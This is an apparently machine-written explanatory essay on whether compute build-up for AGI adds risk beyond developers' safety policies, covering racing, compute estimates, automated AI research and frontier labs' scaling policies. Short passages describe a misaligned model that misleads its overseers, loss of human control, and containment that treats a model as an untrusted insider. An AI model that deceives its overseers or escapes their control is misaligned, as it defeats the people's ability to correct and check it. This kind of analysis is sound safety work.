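# Compute-intensive AGI development and the risk that safety and containment measures leave

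## What would it mean for compute itself to create risk?

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, study and run AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that developers have announced data-centre investments totalling hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's Stargate Project alone involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. Several of these developers say that they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work.

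Much of the worry about AGI is about whether developers can make the finished systems safe. A separate worry is that the build-up of compute may add danger that would remain even if each developer followed a careful safety policy and kept its systems under control. This claim could mean several different things, and whether it is true depends a good deal on which one is meant.

### The basic terms

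An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a developer shows the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model for particular tasks, often by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The whole calculation that produces a model is called a training run, and its size is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

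Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or do a piece of work. It also uses compute, and developers have found that models do better on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming when they use more of it on intermediate steps before answering. Research needs compute too, both to make models more capable and to make them safer. All these uses draw on the same chips, so a chip busy with safety research can't serve customers or advance the technology at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) bases its model of a developer's choices on this constraint.

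Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the term for a system that equals or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train some of the most capable models in existence.

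A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers survive the scrutiny of its human overseers, even though it has the information to tell that the answers are wrong. In the extreme case, people lose control of such a system and have no clear way to regain it.

Developers have two broad kinds of protection against these risks. One is the safe-scaling policy, which lets a developer train or release more capable models only with stated safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who devised the idea in 2023, describes the basic form, in which a company declares that training a model with capability X is unsafe unless protections Y are in place. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that year, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve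 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

The other protection is containment, which means technical limits on what an AI system can reach or do, and on who can take its weights. A developer might cut a system off from the internet, restrict the files it can change, monitor its actions, and let fewer employees copy the model. Shah and colleagues treat some of these measures as a second line of defence in case training fails to produce an aligned model. They would handle the model as a security team handles an insider it does not trust.

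### Three meanings of "independent of safety measures"

The mildest version of the claim is that some risk remains once safety measures are in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to estimate this residual risk in its periodic Risk Reports. Compute matters to residual risk because more compute tends to produce more capable models, and Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap between a system and its overseer widens.

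Even a small risk also adds up over time. Researchers who model these dangers use the term "hazard" for the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which accumulates to 0.12 over a year and makes the probability of a catastrophe in that year 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

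Calling residual risk "independent" of safeguards is imprecise, because better safeguards reduce it and perfect ones would eliminate it. Someone who means only residual risk is claiming that safeguards are imperfect, which is true and important but not specific to compute.

In a stronger version of the claim, a developer's compute can create risk by changing how fast and how carefully its rivals proceed. Suppose a company announces an enormous data centre, and a competitor, afraid of falling behind, cuts its testing from six months to two. The company's own models may be safe, but the added risk comes from the competitor, which the company's safety policy doesn't cover. That risk could arise before the new chips are even running, because the competitor is reacting to what it expects them to do.

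The owner of the compute may change its behaviour too. Anthropic's policy documents one case where a developer's caution depends on its competitors. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever anyone else did. It dropped that approach in the February 2026 version, arguing that the overall risk depends on many developers. In the current text, Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed if it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

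Shah and colleagues' category of structural risk covers this kind of harm. Structural harms arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one system's alignment or safety controls would have prevented them. Shah and colleagues leave structural risk outside their plan because addressing it often requires new norms or institutions that a single developer cannot supply. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, gives it far more weight and suggests that the greatest near-term threat to humanity's existence may be the competition to build AGI rather than misaligned AGI.

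This kind of danger does not depend on the safety measures of the developer that bought the compute, but it may well depend on those of frontier developers as a group. If every frontier developer kept to a strict safety policy no matter how far behind it fell, most of the danger would disappear. The risk therefore depends largely on whether developers keep to their safety policies under competitive pressure.

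AI can also cause harm while doing what its owner wants. For example, a small group could use obedient AI to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but argue that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They also think that many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely. A system that faithfully follows instructions will also follow bad ones. They add that techniques without this drawback are possible in principle.

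*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies several independent risks of catastrophe from AI, where a catastrophe means at least 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. It holds that solving alignment in every frontier system would eliminate only one of these risks. Another could arise without anyone intending harm, if competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems that each behave as intended, until society no longer responds to human control.

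The usual vocabulary of AI safety can obscure this kind of harm. Shah and colleagues use "misuse" and "misalignment" for harm "against the intent of the developer", caused by a user or by the AI system respectively, so neither term covers harm that the developer intends. Anthropic's policy partly addresses such harm. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to bind a company's own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO". Safety measures could therefore reduce this danger too, provided they constrain the developer as well as the AI system.

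### Two developers, with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers, which are not estimates, shows how these claims differ. Suppose one developer is already building AGI and, on its own, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second, very careful developer then buys enough compute to compete. Its own systems have only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but its arrival alarms the first developer into hurrying, which raises the first developer's chance to 20%.

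The world avoids catastrophe only if both developers avoid causing one. If the two chances are independent, the probability that both do is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.792 = 20.8%, roughly double what it was before the careful developer arrived.

| Case | Newcomer's own chance | Rival's chance | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival alone | none | 10% | 10% |
| Newcomer enters, rival does not react | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
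| Newcomer enters, rival hurries | 1% | 20% | 20.8% |
| Newcomer has perfect safety, rival hurries | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Both hurry | 3% | 20% | 22.4% |
| Newcomer enters, rival becomes more careful | 1% | 6% | 6.9% |

Entry adds 10.8 percentage points when the rival hurries, and the newcomer's residual risk accounts for less than one of them. Even if safety spending eliminated that risk, the total would fall only from 20.8% to 20%. Assuming that the two risks are independent makes little difference. The total would be 20% if the newcomer could cause a catastrophe only in cases where the rival also caused one, and 21% if the two catastrophes could never coincide.

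The choice of baseline matters far more. Anthropic's policy allows for what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a developer's systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. By that reasoning, the newcomer would be responsible for 0.8 points if the analysis were done after entry, with the rival's 20% taken as given. Compared with a world in which it stayed out, the newcomer would be responsible for 10.8. Both figures are correct, but only the second bears on whether the newcomer should have bought the compute.

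If the newcomer's arrival instead makes the rival more careful, perhaps because customers and regulators start to expect the newcomer's standards, the rival's chance might fall from 10% to 6%. The total risk is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.94), or about 6.9%, so entry has made the world safer even though it added a second source of danger. A smaller improvement would also be enough, because with a newcomer whose own chance is 1%, the total drops below the original 10% once the rival's chance falls below about 9.1%. For a developer this careful, whether entry raises or lowers the total risk depends almost entirely on how the rival responds.

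There are reasons to expect either response. In the formal model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), more competitors make the race riskier. But according to UChicago Harris (2026), the model also implies that competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits itself to caution. Gan also finds that rivals slow down when one laboratory holds back, but only partly. In its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI hopes that other companies will copy the Risk Reports in Anthropic's revised policy, but worries that they will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

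There is some experimental evidence on hurrying. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, with the unsafe choice offering higher immediate payoffs and faster progress. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. However, those who chose the unsafe option and won or tied risked a setback only to themselves, so the experiment is little guide to how people would behave if a catastrophe also harmed the loser.

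The table also leaves out harm from AI that obeys its owner. The newcomer's success might also bring a 5% chance (again invented, and independent of the other risks) that its leaders would use their systems to take power. If so, the total in the hurried case would rise from 20.8% to 24.8%, and better alignment would not reduce this added risk.

### The positions people defend

One answer is that compute is inert and only unsafe systems are dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and traces the danger to how developers train, test and restrain their models. But he also says the risk depends on the societies that govern AI.

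Others answer that compute drives races and concentrates power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time and fewer resources for alignment work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the risk of catastrophe may not restrain anyone, because misaligned AGI would harm the winner and the loser alike, so neither has a reason to let the other go first.

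A third camp holds that compute lowers risk when careful developers have it. Anthropic argues that if a responsible developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. A blunter version of this argument is "if we don't build it, they will", which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes.

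Some people think the catastrophic scenarios are themselves unlikely. Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, gives this view limited support. It judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but found them improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Its contributors disagreed about how severe the risks may become. Doubt about the scenarios lowers the stakes but doesn't settle whether compute raises or lowers the risk. If every chance in the hurried case were a tenth as large, the rival's would go from 1% to 2%, the newcomer would add 0.1%, and entry would still raise the total from 1% to about 2.1%.

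## What does more compute let an AI developer do?

The rival in that example hurries because it expects the newcomer to build highly capable AI with its chips. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on how much compute developers have and what they can do with it.

### How much compute there is

Most published figures are estimates, because developers seldom disclose how many chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, based its estimates on disclosed power capacity, financial filings, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres. It measures each developer's mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same combined peak speed. One H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second.

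| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about 17-fold over those two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside the parent companies knows how they divide their chips between frontier AI, cloud customers and other work.

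These developers still used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI's share of the running compute was probably 10% to 15%.

Some single sites now hold more computing power than a whole company had a few years ago. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2023. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 500,000 for Anthropic, and the two Colossus data centres in Memphis, which belong to Elon Musk's SpaceX, held about 550,000. By May 2026 SpaceX was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million and had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

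National shares are harder to work out, because a company from one country can own chips in a second and rent them to a developer in a third. All five developers in the table belong to American companies. Two of the parent companies, Google and Meta, owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the American share by ownership was at least that large. Financial accounts are available for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai $216 million in the year to June 2025. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion in 2024, or 23 to 35 times as much. These figures don't show the gap between the two countries, because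 much larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance also develop AI.

Spending is rising about as fast as the chip counts. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to press reports, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026). It spent more than that in the first half of 2026.

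### One pool of chips, several uses

A developer can move much of its compute from one job to another. Anthropic describes its own compute as "a single, fungible pool" in its stock-market filing, which Gan quotes. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Anthropic used most of Project Rainier's chips to answer customers' requests, but switched some of them to training in the evening and paused those runs when customers returned in the daytime.

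A developer can use more compute to serve customers, which brings in revenue directly. It can also do more capability research. Before a developer commits to a large training run, its researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that are never released. With a million H100-equivalents, they could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Safety research uses the same kinds of experiment to find out how models misbehave and how to prevent it.

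The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of a developer's compute spending. Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's compute spending for 2024 from documents that the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on research and development. Epoch AI also estimated that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released or announced from April 2024 through March 2025 cost about $500 million in total. These runs included GPT-4.5's, which probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five months. The other $4.5 billion of research and development spending was about two thirds of the $6.8 billion total.

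Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute therefore appears to have gone to experiments, if "experiments" includes basic research, artificial data and unreleased models. The estimate is imperfect because the investor documents contained projections for the last quarter, and the total leaves out the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. But the pattern doesn't seem unique to OpenAI. Denain and Wu put the final runs at 9.6% of research and development spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

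More compute lets a developer train a bigger model and try many more ideas, so the size of its largest training run is a poor guide to its research capacity.

The split of compute between research and customers changes from year to year. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between them in 2025. Gan calculates that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) supports this with figures from the company's accounts, which show that $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion spent on compute, or 27%, went to serving paying customers.

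The other 73% includes free use of Claude and Anthropic staff's use of it for their own work, as well as research. Tom's Hardware allowed up to $640 million for free access, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. Gan's 2025 equivalent of the 73% figure was 62%, so the share can change considerably within a year.

Safety research seems to get a small share of compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute during one week of 2026, based on staff's best-effort labels. If research accounted for the full 73%, safety's share of all compute spending would be a little over 4%. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, so the commitment did not grow when OpenAI bought more. Safety research also overlaps with other AI research, since a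 method that makes a model easier to control can make it more useful too. The share of compute alone does not determine how much risk safety research removes.

### Running many copies

A company that has trained a model can copy it at almost no cost, and its compute determines how many copies can work at once. Two rules of thumb give a rough estimate of that number. Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) of training data. Running the trained model takes about 2 per parameter for each token. Training takes more operations because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much calculation as producing the output.

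Take an invented model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and learns from 50 trillion tokens. Training it costs

6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Generating one token costs 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the compute that trained the model could also generate

(3 × 10^25) ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 1.5 × 10^14 tokens,

or 150 trillion. The number of parameters cancels out. Under these rules, the compute for a training run always generates three times as many tokens as the model learned from.

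Suppose a copy of the model working at 10 tokens a second does the job of one person. Running nonstop, it would generate about 315 million tokens a year, so 150 trillion tokens would amount to about 480,000 years of nonstop work. A person who works 2,000 hours a year works less than a quarter of the time, so this would equal over two million human working years. If the chips took three months to train the model, they could run about 1.9 million copies at once for the next three months.

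This calculation leaves out much, and most of the omissions make the number too large. Chips spend more of their time waiting during inference than during training. Denain and Wu assume that training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 5% to 20% for training that consists largely of inference. A copy also uses compute to read instructions, documents and its own earlier work.

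| Assumption | Worker-years | Copies running for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Inference as efficient as training | 480,000 | 1.9 million |
| Inference a third as efficient | 160,000 | 640,000 |
| The same, and each copy reads nine tokens for every one it writes | 16,000 | 64,000 |

The last row may be too pessimistic, because a well-designed system stores the results of earlier reading instead of repeating the work. Even under that row's assumptions, one H100 could support five copies of the invented model if inference runs at 10% of peak speed. At that rate, 1% of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025 would run about 87,000 copies.

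Whether a copy is worth one worker is much more uncertain than any of these. Today's models can write code faster than any person and still fail at jobs that take weeks. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may add less than a thousand different people would. Nor will extra copies speed up work that can't be divided, such as a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

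### Faster AI research and its bottlenecks

The most consequential use of these copies may be AI research. If AI systems came to do most of it, better models would be better researchers, which would then build even better models. Rapid, self-reinforcing progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion. The developer would use compute both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments.

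Anthropic already uses some of its compute in this way. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports figures from the company's amended filing. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, overtook its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. The value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. In September, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code. It also ran experiments, prepared training data and carried out safety audits. Anthropic expects this use to keep accelerating its development, and acknowledges that using AI to build AI could pose a considerable safety risk.

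Many people doubt that more AI researchers would speed things up much, because research also needs experiments, which take chips and time. Suppose a project takes ten months, of which people spend six thinking and writing code and four waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 months, which is only about 2.2 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI researcher could not finish it in less than four months.

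But the same example shows that automation makes extra compute more valuable, which gives a developer more reason to buy chips when experiments are the bottleneck. If the experiments can run side by side, doubling the chips before automation would cut the project from ten months to eight, a speed-up of 1.25 times. After automation, it would cut the project from 4.6 months to 2.6, a speed-up of almost 1.8 times. Choosing experiments better, so that only half as many were needed, would have the same effect.

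The severity of the bottleneck would depend on how well good judgement can replace experiments. If every new idea needs a fixed amount of testing, a large number of AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting to run tests. The wait will matter much less if they can predict the results of large tests from small ones.

Gan's model of a developer assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute assigned to it, so doubling that compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast. In the model, a developer that would take 18 months to reach far more capable AI takes only 4.1 months longer if it halves the share of compute it assigns to research, partly because its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. Gan also assumes that, for the same compute, the best AI model at the end makes research ten times as fast as at the start. This second assumption rules out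 a severe bottleneck, so the model cannot be used to test whether one exists.

In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs, which suggests that finding out what works is expensive. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier could avoid some of this expense by copying successful ideas and skipping many experiments, and could therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. The MiniMax result also depends heavily on its video models. Without them, the share it spent on final runs falls to about 12%, though Denain and Wu regard that figure as a lower bound.

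Anthropic's experience doesn't settle the matter either. Each of its engineers now contributes more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, but the amount of code is a weak measure of research progress. The company's spending on compute for training, research and internal use also rose almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Even if research sped up, these figures can't show how much was due to the AI workers and how much to the additional chips.

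Physical construction could be a harder limit to overcome. Using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated how long developers must wait for compute at different scales. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a data centre usually takes one to two years. Upgrading a chip factory takes around two years, and building a new one takes four to five. Epoch AI expected every tenfold increase in compute to add about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

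So far the leading companies have not slowed much. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2025 and planned to triple its spending in 2026, whereas the mid-2025 forecast started from spending growth of 2.2 times a year. SpaceX's first Colossus data centre took 122 days to build. Developers can also expand without building anything by taking over chips that someone else was using, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

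AI developers can expand their compute faster than the world's total only until they hold most of it. In a scenario from Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third annually, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% in five. After that, they could grow no faster than chip production. Sustaining fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its investment in AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

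These limits affect how fast the stock of chips can grow, but they don't stop a developer from using the chips it already has in new ways. In the forecasts that Gan cites, the median length of a takeoff, the period in which automated research carries AI far beyond human experts, is between 9 and 18 months. A new chip factory could not open in that time. If those forecasts are roughly right, an intelligence explosion would run mainly on chips that developers had already installed or ordered, and the compute they are buying now would largely determine its speed. Long construction times would then protect the world mostly before a takeoff began.

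### Do the bills press developers to release models?

Anthropic reserves much of its compute 12 to 18 months before using it, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which $441 billion (70%) is non-cancellable. Tom's Hardware calculated a total of roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from the investment newsletter Cabot Wealth, cites $895 billion through 2045 from the amended filing of 2 November, with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030. The totals probably differ because they include different obligations, but all are far larger than Anthropic's revenue, which was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

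Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered. Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), the company will have to bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its spending commitments.

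Such bills push a developer to release models early less than they seem to, because Anthropic owes the money whether or not it releases anything. Suppose that a new model would add $5 billion a month to revenue, an invented figure. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. If it paid for compute only when it used it, a month's delay would lose it about $4.25 billion. If it has already paid for the chips and they stand idle, it loses up to $5 billion. The contract makes delay more expensive, but most of the cost would exist without it.

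A company short of cash, however, may be unable to bear even a short delay. Anthropic is not short of cash at present. It held $122 billion at the end of June 2026, enough to cover more than a year of the five largest deals, and Tully reports that it expected to raise another $100 billion by selling shares. OpenAI looked weaker in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites reported accounts with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. A developer in that position depends on investors, who may want to see new products before they provide more money.

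Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure affects decisions about models. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI could have put more time and compute into training GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025, and probably chose not to because of strong market pressures. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5 to try to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). In both cases, competition for customers is a more likely cause than the companies' contracts for compute, which may have played no part.

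However, Anthropic stated in its filing that it has delayed releases and restricted access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. This is the company's own account, written for investors, but the filing also suggests that Anthropic could afford the delays and restrictions, because customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had available. As long as that remains true, the company can keep its chips in use running existing models while it tests a new one.

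Chip owners can also earn money by renting their chips out, without releasing a model of their own. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month into 2029, although Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) notes that Anthropic can withdraw with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Renting chips out relieves the pressure on their owner, but in this case it also gave a rival frontier developer the use of them.

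*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a special class of shares keeps power with Anthropic's seven founders, so outside shareholders would struggle to force a release. The company also warned investors that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt it had abandoned its values. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

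The contracts would put the most pressure on Anthropic if its revenue stalled while the payments were rising, which has not happened yet. Its revenue grew by about 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026. That was still very fast, but only about a third of the previous quarter's rate, and most of the $450 billion falls due over the following four years.

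## Do safe-scaling policies and containment remove the risk?

If Anthropic's revenue stalled, its safety policy would be one of the main obstacles to releasing a dangerous model early. The company calls that policy voluntary. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks. But developers still write most of the rules themselves and largely judge their own compliance.

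### From threshold to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is an older text, but the method is easiest to follow there. The policy set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model much more dangerous, and matched each with safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached it needed "ASL-3" protections, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and keep non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights.

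Anthropic used compute to help decide when to test a model. It fully tested any new model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it had fully tested. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as extra calculation. The testers had to show that the model was well short of every threshold. If they couldn't show this for a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. Before releasing the model, the company would then have to add the required safeguards, check that they worked, and test the model again in case it needed stronger ones.

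Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the thresholds but drops the fixed lists of controls for future models, which the company came to see as too rigid. Developers should instead make a strong argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research has doubled the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two years' gain, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

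For models past that line, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that state-backed thieves, malicious employees and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its own commitments are more modest and include research into better security, logs of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and a published report. The company says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

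In July, Anthropic also clarified that a model does not cross the threshold merely because research would be far slower without it. If AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere, so that overall progress stayed steady, they would not cross the threshold. A company could therefore rely on AI for much of its research without triggering the strictest part of the policy.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Outside review is required only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model past the research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk.

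OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tie safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. Models at the "High" level need safeguards before release, and those at the "Critical" level also need them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and links them to measures against theft and misuse.

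### Clauses about competitors

All three companies' policies allow for changes in response to rivals. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than that rival. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

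PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic removed that pledge in its February 2026 rewrite. It now makes industry-wide recommendations but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

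The old pledge also had exceptions. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version went further and allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Instead of starting from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were lax, Anthropic now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

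| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | Delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
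| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay |

The last row describes the situation that most worries people about a race. In that situation, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement, though the company writes that it would strongly consider a pause even in cases its commitments don't cover.

Reactions to the rewrite depended partly on what Anthropic had promised before. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that people could easily have seen the earlier policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the essay considered the change massive because the old text had been presented as unconditional.

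A firm pledge could also backfire, because a company that must stop when its models cross a threshold has a reason to decide that they haven't crossed it. Anthropic faced a similar decision in February 2026. Its old policy required it to show that it had reduced the dangers of misalignment to acceptable levels once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. This sequence doesn't prove that the burden of meeting the requirement affected the decision, but Anthropic would have had to meet it if it had decided otherwise.

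GovAI prefers an honest conditional policy to a pledge that a company won't keep, and had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But it also thinks a pause under the pledge would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company goes ahead is unlikely to have the same effect.

### Pauses and withheld models

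Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic suspended general release of new frontier models on 30 November 2026 and postponed early training of its next one from November to January. Newly trained models must also wait 14 days before they work on AI research. Anthropic is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security and to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights.

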